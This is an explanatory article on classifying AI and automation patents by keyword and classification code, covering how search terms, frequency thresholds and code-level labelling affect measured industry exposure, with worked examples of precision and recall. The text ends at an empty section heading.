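# Classifying AI and automation patents by keyword: how search terms and thresholds shape measured exposure

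## What patents record and how they become a measure of exposure

In the economics of technology, exposure means how strongly an industry or occupation is linked to a technology such as robotics or artificial intelligence (AI). Economists need to measure it before they can study whether more exposed industries shed workers, pay them differently or grow faster. They often use patents, which go back decades, are public, and describe new machines and programs in technical detail. A researcher identifies the automation or AI patents, assigns them to industries and compares the industries.

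AI and automation patents are hard to identify because patent offices keep no single, agreed class for either technology. Researchers build their own classes, often by choosing keywords such as "robot" and labeling a patent by whether those words appear in its text. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2024) compares four established ways of finding AI patents on the same body of United States patents. The AI share of all patents in 2019 ranged from 3 to 17 percent, depending on the method.

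### What a patent document contains

A patent gives its owner the right, for a limited time, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In return, the owner must disclose how the invention works. The ipHandbook, a guide to managing intellectual property, divides a patent document into three parts: a front page of bibliographic data, a description of the invention, and the claims, which define what the patent protects. The front page lists the title, the names of the inventors and the applicant, the dates, a short abstract, citations to earlier patents and articles, and the classification codes assigned by a patent office.

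A keyword search can cover any part of a patent's text, and the choice of part affects the results. WIPO, the World Intellectual Property Organization, teaches applicants in its drafting manual to include a "background art" section on what already exists in the field, so a match there may refer to somebody else's machine. Claims avoid that problem but are much shorter, so they contain fewer words to match. A patent also doesn't have to explain what the invention is for. Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, a study of whether higher wages lead firms to invent more labour-saving machinery, note that applicants can often describe the same invention with or without the expected keywords.

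### Applications, grants and families

After an inventor files an application, the patent office normally publishes it, examines it, and then grants or refuses the patent. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) covers 15.4 million United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) documents from 1976 to 2023, including both granted patents and published applications. An invention with both documents appears twice in such a dataset, so a researcher has to decide which one to count.

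Counting only granted patents distorts comparisons between countries. Japan's patent office, for example, grants a patent only if the applicant requests an examination, and applicants often wait to do so until someone challenges their rights. Hémous and colleagues therefore count applications instead.

A second problem is that one invention can have patents in several countries. A patent applies only in the country that granted it, so a firm that wants protection in Germany, Japan and the United States needs one in each. The three applications form a patent family and refer back to an earlier filing, called the "priority". The European Patent Office (EPO) uses two definitions of a family, one stricter than the other. In the stricter *DOCDB simple patent family*, all members have exactly the same priorities and cover a single invention. In the *INPADOC extended patent family*, a member needs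 to share only one priority with one other member, and their contents may be only similar.

Many studies also drop families that exist in only one country. Hémous and colleagues keep biadic families, those with applications in at least two countries, because earlier research found them to be of higher quality. The filter also evens out differences in national patenting habits, since several small patents in Japan often cover what one broad patent covers in the United States. Text remains scarce, however. Of the 549,000 biadic machinery families they found for 1997 to 2011, only around 82,000 include a European patent with a description in English, so researchers have to rely on classification codes for the rest.

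### How the codes nest

The International Patent Classification (IPC), which WIPO maintains, divides patentable technology into eight sections, A to H, and each section into narrower levels. The Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), which the EPO and the USPTO use, extends the IPC to about 250,000 codes. The titles below, some shortened, come from WIPO's *B25B* (2021), the published scheme for class B25, except those in the last row, which come from the CPC.

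| Level | Code | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Section | B | Performing operations; transporting |
| Class | B25 | Hand tools, workshop equipment, manipulators |
| Subclass | B25J | Manipulators; chambers with manipulation devices |
| Main group | B25J 13/00 | Controls for manipulators |
| Subgroup | B25J 13/08 | Controls that use sensing devices |
| CPC-only subgroup | B25J 13/085 | Force or torque sensors |

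Economists write the main group as B25J13 and loosely call it a 6-digit code. A patent usually has several codes, so a patent on a welding robot may have one from B25J and another from B23K, a subclass of machine tools.

The classification level a researcher chooses affects which patents are captured. A search for robots that used all of class B25 would include wrenches and hammers. Subclass B25J is a much closer match, and most of the manipulators in it are industrial robots, according to the USPTO's *CPC* (2025) definition. But it also includes glove-boxes and shelf-reachers that a person moves by hand. Even main group B25J13 covers foot pedals and hand grips alongside sensors and voice control. Researchers still have a practical reason to stop at main groups. WIPO's *Guide to the International Patent Classification* (2026) allows offices without the expertise for finer classification to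 use main groups only, so a missing subgroup code may reflect the office rather than the invention.

### Why neither technology has its own code

The IPC exists mainly so that examiners can find earlier inventions and judge whether an application is new. WIPO lists statistics among its further purposes. Examiners therefore sort inventions by what they are and how they work. Hémous and colleagues instead define automation by its economic effect, as equipment that allows machines to replace workers in some tasks. Ready-made groups of codes exist for fossil fuel engines, but none exists for automation in machinery. Automatic looms are classified with textiles, and computer-controlled lathes with machine tools. Robots are spread across sections, with surgical manipulators in section A and semiconductor wafer-handling robots in section H.

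The most obvious code for AI, subclass G06N, covers neural networks, machine learning and knowledge-based systems, but it is both too broad and too narrow to identify AI patents by itself. WIPO's *G06N* (2025) also includes quantum computing and computers made of DNA. Under the USPTO's *CPC Definition* (2026) of the subclass, an invention that uses a neural network without describing the network itself is classified only in its field of application, so a patent on spotting tumours with a standard network may have no G06N code. WIPO's *PATENTSCOPE Artificial Intelligence Index*, a set of ready-made searches, therefore combines key phrases with codes from outside G06N, such as a group in G05B (control systems) for fuzzy logic. In the USPTO's *Inventing AI*, patents containing AI appear in about 9 percent of the office's technology subclasses in 1976 and in more than 42 percent by 2018.

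The codes also change. Machine learning got its own main group, G06N 20/00, only in 2019, and the subgroups for convolutional and generative networks date from 2023. Offices reclassify older documents after a revision, but two researchers who search the same codes some years apart may still get different patents.

Automation and AI are also separate targets. A lathe that follows a fixed numerical program does a machinist's work without AI, while a program that transcribes speech is AI but does not appear among machinery patents. The two overlap in robotics, for instance in an arm that learns from camera images how to grip a part. The keyword lists overlap more than the technologies do. Hötte and colleagues compare four methods, one of which searches for robotics as one of its three AI themes, and Hémous and colleagues use "robot" as an automation keyword. A welding robot without AI can therefore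 count as AI in one study and as automation in another, and a regression that includes both measures would count some patents twice.

### From text to label to industry

The procedure of Hémous and colleagues shows each step from patent text to estimated effect. The first step is to label patents from their text, which requires choosing which patents to search, which words to look for, how often they must occur, and whether to label single patents or whole groups. Hémous and colleagues search only machinery patents, about 18 percent of all patents, and take most of their automation keywords from earlier studies. They label technology categories, which are classification codes or combinations of codes. A category counts as automation if its prevalence, the share of its patents with at least one keyword, exceeds a threshold. Every patent family in the category then gets the label, including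 families whose text they did not search.

Some studies classify a patent by the combined wording of many patents with the same code because, they argue, this is a stronger signal than the wording of one patent. This method mislabels exceptions, such as an ordinary gearbox in a category full of robots.

The second link connects labeled patents to industries. Patents carry technology codes but no industry codes, so researchers need a concordance, a table that converts one into the other. The main choice is between the sector of invention and the sector of use. For example, a machinery maker may invent a packing robot that a food factory buys and uses. To study workers in the industries that use the machines, Hémous and colleagues assign patents to the inventing industries, then trace them to the using industries with a 1997 table of investment flows, which records the equipment that industries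 buy from one another.

### Exposure as a count and as a share

Once the patents have industries, the researcher can measure exposure in two ways. Write L for the label of a patent (1 if automation, 0 if not) and w for the fraction of the patent that the concordance gives to a certain industry. Summing over all machinery patents:

- exposure as a count = sum of w × L
- exposure as a share = (sum of w × L) ÷ (sum of w)

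Suppose one industry receives 2,000 machinery patents, of which 100 are for automation, and another receives 200, of which 30 are for automation. The first industry is more than three times as exposed by count, but the second is three times as exposed by share, with 15 percent against 5 percent.

Counts of automation patents mostly reflect how much machinery an industry buys. Hémous and colleagues found that, across sectors, the log counts of automation patents and other machinery patents have a correlation of 0.99. A regression on the count could hardly separate the effect of automation from that of machinery in general, which is a good reason for their choice to use automation's share of machinery patents instead. But in an industry with few machinery patents, a few labels can change the share a lot. The share also falls whenever other machinery invention speeds up, even if automation has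 not slowed.

The last link is the regression, where the researcher chooses an outcome, a period and the other variables to hold constant. Hémous and colleagues estimate, for 133 United States sectors between 1980 and 1998,

ΔT = β₀ + β₁ΔC + β₂A + ε

where ΔT is the change in an industry's routine work, ΔC the change in its use of computers, A its automation share and ε whatever the other terms leave unexplained. They also add an indicator for manufacturing. Their estimate of β₂ for routine cognitive tasks, such as inspection, is about −142. Since A runs from 0 to 1, one more percentage point of automation patents goes with a fall of 1.4 centiles per decade, on a scale that ranks industries by their routine work in 1960.

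Labelling errors that shift an industry's share by one percentage point could reorder much of the list, because shares differ little between industries. The average is 7.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and shares range from 4.2 percent (bowling alleys and billiard parlours) to 11.0 percent (car repair shops).

### Errors in the labels

A labelling method produces a false positive when it labels a non-automation patent as automation, and a false negative when it misses an automation patent. The table shows a made-up set of 1,000 patents.

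| | Truly automation | Not automation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled automation | 80 | 40 (false positives) | 120 |
| Not labelled | 20 (false negatives) | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of labelled patents that are in fact automation patents, here 80 of 120, or 67 percent. Recall is the share of true automation patents that the method finds, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The base rate is the true share of automation patents in the group, here 100 of 1,000, or 10 percent. Accuracy is a poor guide when the base rate is low. The method in the table classifies 94 percent of the patents correctly, but a method that labelled nothing would still classify 90 percent correctly.

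Pairolero and colleagues checked patents on which their new AI classifier and its predecessor disagreed. On these patents, the new classifier had 68 percent precision and 79 percent recall, compared with 50 percent and 21 percent for the old one. The sample contained only these hard cases, so the figures do not describe the dataset as a whole. Each classifier gives a patent a score between 0 and 1, and raising the cut-off for the AI label increases precision but lowers recall.

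Classification errors affect measured exposure by changing the share of patents labeled as automation. The method in the table gives a share of 12 percent when the true share is 10 percent, because false positives outnumber false negatives. With 20 of each, the measured share would be correct, but a fifth of the patents labeled as automation would still be wrong. In an industry where 20 of 1,000 patents are automation patents, the same method, with the same error rates, correctly labels 16 of them and wrongly labels about 44 of the other 980. Precision drops to 27 percent, and the measured share is 6 percent, three times the true share. The true gap between the two industries is 8 percentage points, but the measured gap is 6.

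### What patents cannot show

Even perfectly labelled patents would miss some inventions, because firms keep some secret and release others openly without a patent. Hötte and colleagues describe patents as a small niche of an AI ecosystem that also depends on data, skilled people and physical capital, so patent counts probably miss many AI inventions. Patents also record what has been invented, not whether firms use it. A concordance may assign many automation patents to an industry whose factories still run old machines. Routine work fell faster in sectors with higher automation shares, which is some indirect evidence that firms there bought the new equipment. *AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI and work by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), criticizes the prevailing exposure measures more broadly for assessing whether automation is feasible while ignoring the economic,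 legal and social factors that decide how fast it arrives. Researchers who want to study adoption need other data, such as surveys of firms or records of equipment purchases.

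## Choosing the search terms

A keyword method finds only patents that match its search terms. Terms that are too broad bring in many inventions that replace no workers, while a missing term can exclude a whole technology and make the industries that use it look less exposed than they are.

Hémous and colleagues give every word on their automation list with the conditions under which it counts, so other researchers can check each decision. The full list is in the June 2024 version of their study, and the final version appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025.

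### An automation list taken from factory surveys

Anyone who writes a keyword list can keep changing it until the results look right. To limit that freedom, Hémous and colleagues took most of their terms from two earlier studies. Doms, Dunne and Troske (1997) used a United States Census survey that asked manufacturers in 1988 and 1993 which technologies they had in their plants. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) identified the import categories in trade data that contain automation equipment. Five of the eight keyword groups below come from these studies. Hémous and colleagues added the words for 3D printing and labour and widened the "automat*" group.

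| Keyword group | When a patent counts as a match | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Automat* | "Automation" or "automatization"; any automat* word at least five times; or an automat* word or "autonomous" in the same sentence as a machine or task word, at least twice | Mixed |
| Robot* | Any use, except surgical and medical robots | Earlier studies |
| Numerical control | "Numerical control", "CNC" or "NC" in the same sentence as a secondary word | Earlier studies |
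| Computer-aided design and manufacturing | "Computer-aided" in the same patent as a secondary word; "CAD" or "CAM" in the same sentence as one, without "content addressable memory" | Earlier studies |
| Flexible manufacturing | Any use | Earlier studies |
| Programmable logic control | The full phrase, or "PLC" without "power line" | Earlier studies |
| 3D printing | "3D print*", "additive manufacturing" or "additive layer manufacturing" | Own |
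| Labour | "Labor", "labour" or "laborious" | Own |

An asterisk stands for any ending, so "robot*" also matches "robots" and "robotic". The secondary words are "machine", "machining", "manufacturing", "equipment" and "apparatus".

Most of the conditions exclude false matches. The stem "automat*" causes the most trouble because it matches "automatic transmission" in patents that mention a car. To filter out passing mentions, the search counts a patent only if it uses the stem at least five times, or at least twice in a sentence with a word such as "welding", "warehouse" or "inspect*". A patent on automatic gearboxes would still pass because it would repeat the phrase dozens of times, but gearboxes mostly fall outside the machinery fields that Hémous and colleagues search.

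Abbreviations are a problem because they can mean different things in different fields. CAM stands for computer-aided manufacturing, but also for content addressable memory, which is computer memory that finds data by content instead of location. PLC can mean a programmable logic controller, the small computer that runs a production line, or power line communication, which sends data through electrical wiring. The list drops a match if the text spells out the unwanted meaning, but it can still wrongly count a patent that uses only the abbreviation. Capitals also matter because a cam is an ordinary machine part that turns rotation into back-and-forth movement, so a search that ignored capitals could pick up many machines with no computer in them.

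The secondary words are meant to confirm that the text describes a machine. One of these words has to appear in the same sentence as "CAD" or "CAM", but for "computer-aided" it can appear anywhere in the patent. The looser rule is a weak test, because nearly every machinery patent must contain "machine" or "apparatus" somewhere.

The surveys didn't remove all discretion. Hémous and colleagues settled the exact wording after a lot of experimenting, checking the resulting categories and patents as they went. They left out the survey's computer-network terms because patents that mention a "local area network" didn't seem related to automation, and they chose not to count every laser patent. They set the minimum counts of five and two so that "automat*" would be distributed across categories somewhat like the other words. These decisions seem reasonable to us, but another team could have made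 different ones.

 

The tests on shorter keyword lists are therefore more reassuring than where the words came from. The study's main results hold with the "automat*" words alone, and also without "labor", the only keyword that doesn't name a technology.

### Which words do the work

Some keyword groups cover far more patents than others. Of the 61,497 auto95 biadic families from 1997 to 2011, Hémous and colleagues counted how many also belong to a category that would pass a cut-off on one keyword group alone. At the looser 80th-percentile cut-off, 71 percent pass on "automat*" words, 34 percent on robot words and 13 percent on numerical control. The shares overlap because a family can pass on several groups.

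The order changes at the stricter 95th-percentile cut-off, where robot words alone account for 19 percent of the families and "automat*" words for 9 percent. Robot words are concentrated in a few codes where most patents contain them, such as manipulators mounted on wheels (main group B25J5, 87 percent) and accessories for milking machines (A01J7, 62 percent). "Automat*" words are spread across many kinds of machine, at lower rates. In warehouse storage (B65G1), they appear in 46 percent of patents, compared with 18 percent for robot words.

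Labour words appear in 6 percent of patents in the average machinery main group, compared with 4 percent for robot words. But they rarely cluster in particular groups. Even at the 99.5th percentile of main groups, they appear in only 18 percent of patents, compared with 60 percent for robot words. They can push a borderline category over the threshold, but they can't get a category there on their own. A researcher with time to check only one group of search terms by hand should start with "automat*", since an error there affects the most patents.

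### The software search that came first

Economists had faced the same problem earlier with software. In *An Empirical Look at Software Patents*, Bessen and Hunt (2007) had to identify software patents before they could study why firms were obtaining so many more of them. The United States patent classification mixed software with hardware. The class for the visual representation of data, for example, included software, computer displays and mechanical signs that predated the electronic computer.

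The wording of the patents was no simple guide either, because attorneys adapted it to the law. For years American law presumed that nobody could patent a computer program. After the Supreme Court allowed a patent in 1981 on a rubber-curing process controlled by a program, attorneys learned to present programs as parts of something else. Bessen and Hunt therefore began by defining a software patent as one that covers a logic algorithm for processing data that runs from stored instructions, whether on a disk or in a read-only chip. They read a random sample of patents, noted what the software patents had in common and used those features to develop a search by trial and error.

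The search accepts a patent if its body contains "software", or both "computer" and "program". It then rejects the patent if the title contains "chip", "semiconductor", "bus", "circuit" or "circuitry", or if the body contains "antigen", "antigenic" or "chromatography". The title words remove hardware patents, and the last three remove biochemical patents, which may well mention a computer program for analysing samples. These exclusions can also remove software patents. For example, a patent on a program for planning city bus routes would probably be rejected for having "bus" in its title, a word excluded because it also means the wiring that links parts of a computer. The search found 130,650 software patents granted between 1976 and 1999.

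Hahn and Wallsten called the definition extremely broad and pointed to two wrongly labelled patents. Bessen and Hunt (2004), in *A Reply to Hahn and Wallsten*, answered with error rates, which they found by comparing the search with their own reading of 400 randomly chosen patents. Of the patents that the search labelled as software, 16 percent were not (a precision of 84 percent), and it missed 22 percent of the true software patents (a recall of 78 percent). The two errors mostly offset each other, so the search would count about 7 percent too few software patents (0.78 ÷ 0.84 = 0.93).

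Bessen and Hunt ran the same check on a rival definition by Graham and Mowery, which relied on IPC codes. It had a precision of 70 percent and a recall of 26 percent, so it would count little more than a third of the true number of software patents. The regressions gave broadly the same results with either definition, though standard errors were larger with the IPC definition. This is good evidence that the choice of definition did not drive their conclusion about research spending, but the two definitions give very different counts of software patents.

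The sample is small for such precise rates. Bessen and Hunt later put software's share of all patents at 15 percent. Even if that share held among the 400 sampled patents, each rate would rest on about 60 patents, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. In a second check, on patents that other researchers had classified under a narrower definition, the search missed only 8 percent, and at most 26 percent of its labels were wrong.

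### Word lists for AI

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) asked whether deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was becoming a general tool for research. They split AI into three fields, wrote a keyword list for each, and applied the lists to scientific papers and patents.

| Field | Some of its search terms | Share of AI papers | Share of AI patents |
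|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic systems | Natural language processing, pattern recognition, image matching, symbolic reasoning | 12% | 29% |
| Learning systems | Machine learning, neural network, deep learning, decision-making | 61% | 28% |
| Robotics | Robot, computer vision, sensor network, layered control systems | 22% | 41% |

Unlike the automation list, this one consists only of phrases, with no secondary words or exclusions. Some are loose. "Decision-making" could describe a voting machine, and a "sensor network" may only report temperatures. The trends also depend on which category each term is assigned to. Computer vision counts as robotics and natural language processing as symbolic, although both fields have since come to rely on deep learning. A patent on reading X-rays with a neural network counts as robotics if its title says only "computer vision". Some of the growth in learning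 systems may therefore be counted as robotics or symbolic.

According to Hémous and colleagues, Webb (2020) also selects patents by keyword, but treats robotics, software and AI as three separate technologies before matching the patents to occupations. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern count robots as AI, so "AI exposure" includes robots in their study but not in Webb's.

### Title, abstract or full text

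The part of the text a search covers can change how a patent is classified. For example, a made-up patent titled "Fruit packing apparatus" has an abstract that describes a gripper that places fruit in trays. Deep in the description, it mentions once that the gripper could be mounted on a robot arm and once that a neural network could spot bruised fruit. A search of titles or abstracts for "robot" and "neural network" would miss this patent, but a full-text search would find both terms and could label it as both automation and AI, though the neural network is only an option.

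Titles are short, so a matching term usually describes the invention itself, but many relevant patents have titles that mention only the invention's use. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern found 8,640 patents by searching titles. They also collected 7,347 patents from two classes of the old United States system, 706 for artificial intelligence and 901 for robots. Together the two sets contained 13,615 different patents, so only 2,372 were in both. The title search thus found about a third of the patents in the two classes, and nearly three-quarters of its matches were outside them. Some of these will be AI applied in other fields and some will be false matches on the looser terms, and telling them apart would require reading a sample.

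The choice between searching titles and full text also affects industries unevenly. A robot maker will tend to put "robot" in a patent's title, while a food-machinery firm that builds a robot into a packing line may not. A title search therefore tends to miss more patents from industries that apply the technology than from those that make it. This is a serious drawback for a study of workers in industries that use the technology, and a full-text search makes more sense.

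Full-text searches need stricter conditions, because a long description gives every word many chances to appear. Hémous and colleagues, who search complete European applications, therefore require repeated words and words in the same sentence. Bessen and Hunt instead looked for "software" in the whole document but for "circuit" only in the title, because a title with "circuit" suggests a hardware invention, while the description of almost any computer program may mention a circuit.

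Keyword searches miss some automation inventions even when they cover a patent's full text. Hémous and colleagues show two patents on similar automated storage cabinets. One mentions a robot and pairs "automatic" with "storing", while the other describes an equally labour-saving machine without using any of the keywords. Their method labels the second patent as automation too, because it shares a classification code with many patents that use the keywords.

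### How a list ages

Word lists become outdated as new technologies appear. The Census survey behind the automation list took place when 3D printing was in its infancy, so Hémous and colleagues added words for it. In main group B33Y70, which covers materials for 3D printing, 52 percent of patents contain a word from the list, slightly above the auto95 cut-off of 48 percent. Without the added words, the group would very probably miss the cut-off, yet a new printing powder does not obviously replace anyone's work. Updating a list can thus bring in false positives along with the new technology.

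AI vocabulary has changed much faster. The next table compares terms that were common in AI work by 2025 and 2026 with the list of Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, assuming that the title contains no other AI term.

| Term in the title | Does the 2018 list match it? | Other meanings in patents |
|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | Yes, through "neural network" | Few |
| Large language model | No | Few |
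| Retrieval-augmented generation | No | Few |
| Transformer | No | A device that changes the voltage of an electric current |
| Diffusion model | No | The spread of a gas, of heat, or of impurities in a chip |
| Foundation model | No | Models of the ground under a building |
| AI agent | No | "Agent" alone also means a cleaning or bonding agent |

The 2018 list still matches new terms that contain an old one, such as "graph neural network" or "deep reinforcement learning", but it doesn't match new names that replace the old ones. How many patents it misses as a result depends on whether the search covers titles or full text. A title search would miss a patent called "Fine-tuning a large language model", but a full-text search would very likely find it, because the description would probably mention machine learning or a neural network. A keyword list therefore becomes outdated faster when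 used to search titles than when used to search full text.

Adding the missing terms creates new false matches, most clearly with "transformer." In AI, the word refers to a neural network design from 2017 that underlies most language models, but electrical engineers have patented transformers for well over a century. Searching for the word alone would label makers of power equipment as AI firms and could inflate the measured exposure of electric utilities.

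The two fixes used for the automation list also work for "transformer". The first rejects a match if the text also contains "winding" or "voltage", but this would drop an AI patent that uses a transformer network to detect faults in a power transformer. The second requires a word such as "attention", "encoder" or "language model" in the same sentence. It seems the better choice because it keeps the fault-detection patent as long as one sentence describes the network in those terms. The matches still need checking by hand, since "encoder" is also the name of a sensor that measures rotation.

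Words can also become less informative without changing their meaning. The word "software" in the body of a patent was a much better clue to the nature of the invention in 1980 than it is now that ordinary appliances contain processors. Bessen and Hunt's search would therefore probably have lower precision on patents from 2026 than on those it was built for.

### Keeping a list current

Researchers can take search terms from scientific papers, where new names usually appear first. They collect abstracts of papers that are certainly about AI, such as those from AI conferences, and a comparison set from other subjects. For each phrase, they divide its frequency in the first set by its frequency in the second. If "large language model" appears in 200 of 1,000 AI abstracts and 2 of 1,000 others, its ratio is 100. A general word like "method" has a ratio near 1. Phrases with a high ratio become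 candidates for the list.

The ratio is limited because it measures ambiguity in papers rather than patents. "Transformer" would get a very high score if the comparison set came from biology and economics, where few papers discuss electrical equipment. The researcher should therefore also search the patents for each candidate term and read some of the matches, or at least check their classification codes. For "transformer", many matches in electrical engineering would suggest that the term is picking up patents on electrical equipment.

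Papers and patents also differ in what they emphasize and when. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern found that learning systems grew far ahead of the other two fields in papers after 2009, while the three fields still moved more or less together in patents up to the end of 2014. Patents lag partly because offices generally publish an application about 18 months after the first filing. This delay gives the researcher time to add new terms before they become common in the patent data. But a list weighted towards the topics of scientific papers would have included many terms for learning and few for robots, which were the largest group among the patents.

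Another remedy is to publish the exact search with its date, so that others can repeat it. Poo-Caamaño and German, in *Software Patents*, could reproduce and extend part of Bessen and Hunt's work because the criteria were public. But an old search may miss new patents that describe the same technology in different words, and so show a slowdown that didn't happen.

Researchers who refresh a list of search terms should apply the new version to all years. Suppose an old list finds 1,000 AI patents in 2020 and 1,300 in 2025, while a refreshed list finds 1,100 and 2,200. AI patents grew by 30 percent on the old list and 100 percent on the new one. Using the old list for 2020 and the new one for 2025 would give growth of 120 percent, more than either list gives alone. Researchers can also run both lists over every year to see how much of the trend comes from the new terms.

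A third approach, used by Hémous and colleagues, is to use the words only to choose classification codes, then label later patents by those codes. To test how well this works over time, they repeated the procedure using only European patents from 1978 to 1997. This identified 51,243 (83 percent) of the 61,497 families labeled auto95 using the full period, plus 4,378 others. Using only patents from 1998 to 2017 identified 90 percent. Across main groups, prevalence in the two periods had a correlation of 0.85.

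For machinery, then, old text still identifies mostly the right codes. But because the test kept the keyword list fixed, it shows that the codes are stable without showing whether the list is complete. AI is also a harder case because many of its codes are much newer, and the procedure must be rerun to measure prevalence for any code created since the last run.

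## Setting the frequency threshold

After compiling a keyword list, a researcher must decide how often the words have to appear. Hémous and colleagues set two thresholds. The first determines whether a patent matches the list, which for their most common stem, "automat*", depends on how many times it occurs in the text. The second determines whether a technology category counts as automation, which depends on how many of its patents match.

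### Counting words in one patent

A patent needs five uses of an "automat*" word to qualify, or two in a sentence with a listed word, but only one use of most other keywords. The classification is yes or no, so a patent that mentions a robot once in a list of possible applications gets the same result as a patent on a robot arm that repeats the word two hundred times.

Even with its extra conditions, "automat*" matches 11 percent of patents in the average machinery main group, compared with 4 percent for robot words and 2 percent for numerical control.

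Neither the minimum of five nor the minimum of two accounts for document length. A long patent is more likely than a short one to reach a fixed count through stray mentions. Suppose that an ordinary machinery patent uses an "automat*" word in passing once every 4,000 words on average, and that these mentions are independent. The table shows how often such a patent would match under two possible minimum counts.

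| Length of description | Expected mentions | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 words | 1 | 63% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 words | 2.5 | 92% | 11% |
| 20,000 words | 5 | 99% | 56% |

The minimum of five mentions removes nearly all the accidental matches in the short patent but lets through more than half of them in the longest one. A writer who mentions automatic feeding once will probably mention it again, so the true chances will differ from these. Longer patents will still be more likely to match by accident, and the problem is worse for any keyword that needs only one mention.

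One correction is to use a rate. Five mentions in 4,000 words is 1.25 per thousand, and at that rate a patent of 20,000 words would need 25. But a rate can exclude real matches. A long patent on a complete bakery line may have 3,000 words on its automatic loader and the rest on ovens and dough, and the mentions in the loader section would then fall below the required rate. Another option is to keep the fixed count and check the patents' lengths afterwards. If the matching patents in a category are much longer than the others, the count probably reflects length as well as content.

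### Counting patents in a category

The second threshold applies to prevalence, which for a technology category t is

s(t) = Σ [p in t] × k(p) ÷ Σ [p in t]

Both sums run over the 267,997 machinery applications at the European Patent Office from 1978 to 2018 that have an English description. The bracket [p in t] equals 1 if patent p belongs to category t and 0 otherwise. Similarly, k(p) equals 1 if the text of p matches any of the eight keyword groups and 0 otherwise. The numerator therefore counts the matching patents in the category, and the denominator counts all patents in the category.

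Hémous and colleagues compute this for 983 single main groups, 1,100 pairs of subclasses that occur together on a patent, and 25 combinations of a machinery subclass with class G05 (controlling and regulating) or G06 (computing). Each category must contain at least 100 patents, so the researchers merge smaller main groups within a subclass into one artificial group.

A category is auto90 if its prevalence is above 0.40 and auto95 if it is above 0.48. For the three main groups used as examples, the counts of patents with and without a keyword are approximate because the published prevalences have only two decimals.

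| Main group | What it covers | Patents with text | Prevalence | With a keyword | Without | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B25J9 | Programme-controlled manipulators | 2,809 | 0.86 | 2,420 | 390 | auto95 |
| B65G1 | Storing articles in warehouses or magazines | 1,064 | 0.58 | 620 | 450 | auto95 |
| B23P6 | Restoring or reconditioning objects | 613 | 0.26 | 160 | 450 | Neither |

B23P6 ranks 262nd among nearly a thousand main groups. About a quarter of its patents contain a keyword, well above the median prevalence of 0.18. It still falls below both cut-offs because they admit only the top tenth or the top twentieth of main groups.

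The minimum of 100 patents leaves some labels uncertain. If the English texts are a fair sample of a category's patents worldwide, a category with 100 texts and a prevalence of 0.48 has a standard error of 0.05. Its true prevalence could plausibly be 0.40 or 0.56, which would change the label. Sampling error is not a concern for B65G1, whose prevalence is six or seven standard errors above the auto95 cut-off, with a standard error of about 0.015. A researcher repeating this exercise with fewer texts should raise the minimum, or at least list the small categories close to a cut-off.

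### Which patents end up with the label

After this step, classification depends only on the technology codes. A patent family is auto95 if at least one of its technology categories is auto95. The label therefore also applies to the roughly 450 patents in B65G1 whose text contains no keyword.

Conversely, patents in a category that falls below the threshold get no label from its code, even if they contain a keyword, as 160 patents in B23P6 do. Some of these will get a label from another code. For example, a patent on a machine that repairs turbine blades under program control might also have the code G05B19 (programme-control systems), which has a prevalence of 0.70, enough to make the patent auto95. A patent on a similar machine with only the repair code would not be auto95.

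A patent in a low-prevalence main group can still be auto95 because of another code, but how often this happens varies a great deal. Hémous and colleagues report the share of United States patents that are auto95 in some of these groups. In B66B2201, which covers control systems for lifts, prevalence is 0.19 but only 1 percent of patents are auto95, so most of the patents that mention a keyword must go without the label. In B41J23, which covers the power drives of typewriters and printers, prevalence is only 0.08 but 11 percent of patents are auto95, so more patents get the label than mention a keyword. These comparisons are rough because prevalence is measured on European texts and the auto95 shares on United States patents.

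Since one passing category is enough, a family with many codes has more chances to qualify. If each main group had a 5 percent chance of passing, independently of the others, a family with one code would qualify 5 percent of the time and a family with five codes 23 percent. Codes on the same patent are closely related, so the real difference is smaller. But Hémous and colleagues pool the codes from all members of a family, and a family with applications in many countries may collect codes from several offices. Large international firms could therefore look a little more automation-intensive than small ones because they file in more countries.

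### The case for labelling codes, and its cost

Most biadic machinery families have no English text to search, so the method labels IPC and CPC codes rather than individual patents. Other researchers can then apply the finished list to any patent with these codes, including future patents, without searching text.

Hémous and colleagues also argue that the combined wording of many patents is a stronger signal than the wording of one. By the same reasoning, the word "robot" in a single patent is probably weak evidence about the invention if few other patents in its category use the word. In an early version of the study, *Automating Labor* (2020), Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues report that they often could not tell from reading a single patent whether the invention automated anything, and had to look at several patents from the same technological group before a pattern emerged.

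That argument works only if automation clusters in particular codes. In an invented example, two categories have 1,000 patents each, of which 800 are truly automation patents in the first and 200 in the second. In both categories, 70 percent of the automation patents contain a keyword, and so do 5 percent of the rest.

| | First category | Second category |
|---|---|---|
| True automation patents | 800 | 200 |
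| Patents with a keyword | 570 | 180 |
| Prevalence | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Automation patents if the researcher labels codes | 1,000 | 0 |
| Automation patents if the researcher labels patents | 570 | 180 |

Labelling codes classifies 1,000 patents as automation across the two categories. This equals the true total, but only because 200 wrong labels offset 200 missed automation patents. Labelling single patents classifies 750 as automation, of which 50 are wrong, and misses 300. Neither method is clearly better on this count, but a researcher who cares most about precision would prefer to label single patents.

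For exposure, the gap between the categories matters more than the total. The true automation shares are 80 and 20 percent, a gap of 60 points. Labelling codes widens the gap to 100 points, because one category counts in full and the other not at all. Labelling patents narrows it to 39. Labelling codes will therefore overstate the exposure of an industry that buys its machines mainly from the 80 percent category, and labelling patents will understate it. Real industries draw on many categories, which reduces both errors but does not remove them.

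Labelling codes also hides change within a code. The prevalence of B65G1 pools texts from four decades, and a storage rack from 1980 gets the same label as a robotic warehouse from 2015. If a field gradually became automated while its codes stayed the same, the measure would show only the growth in its number of patents.

### How many families each cut-off lets in

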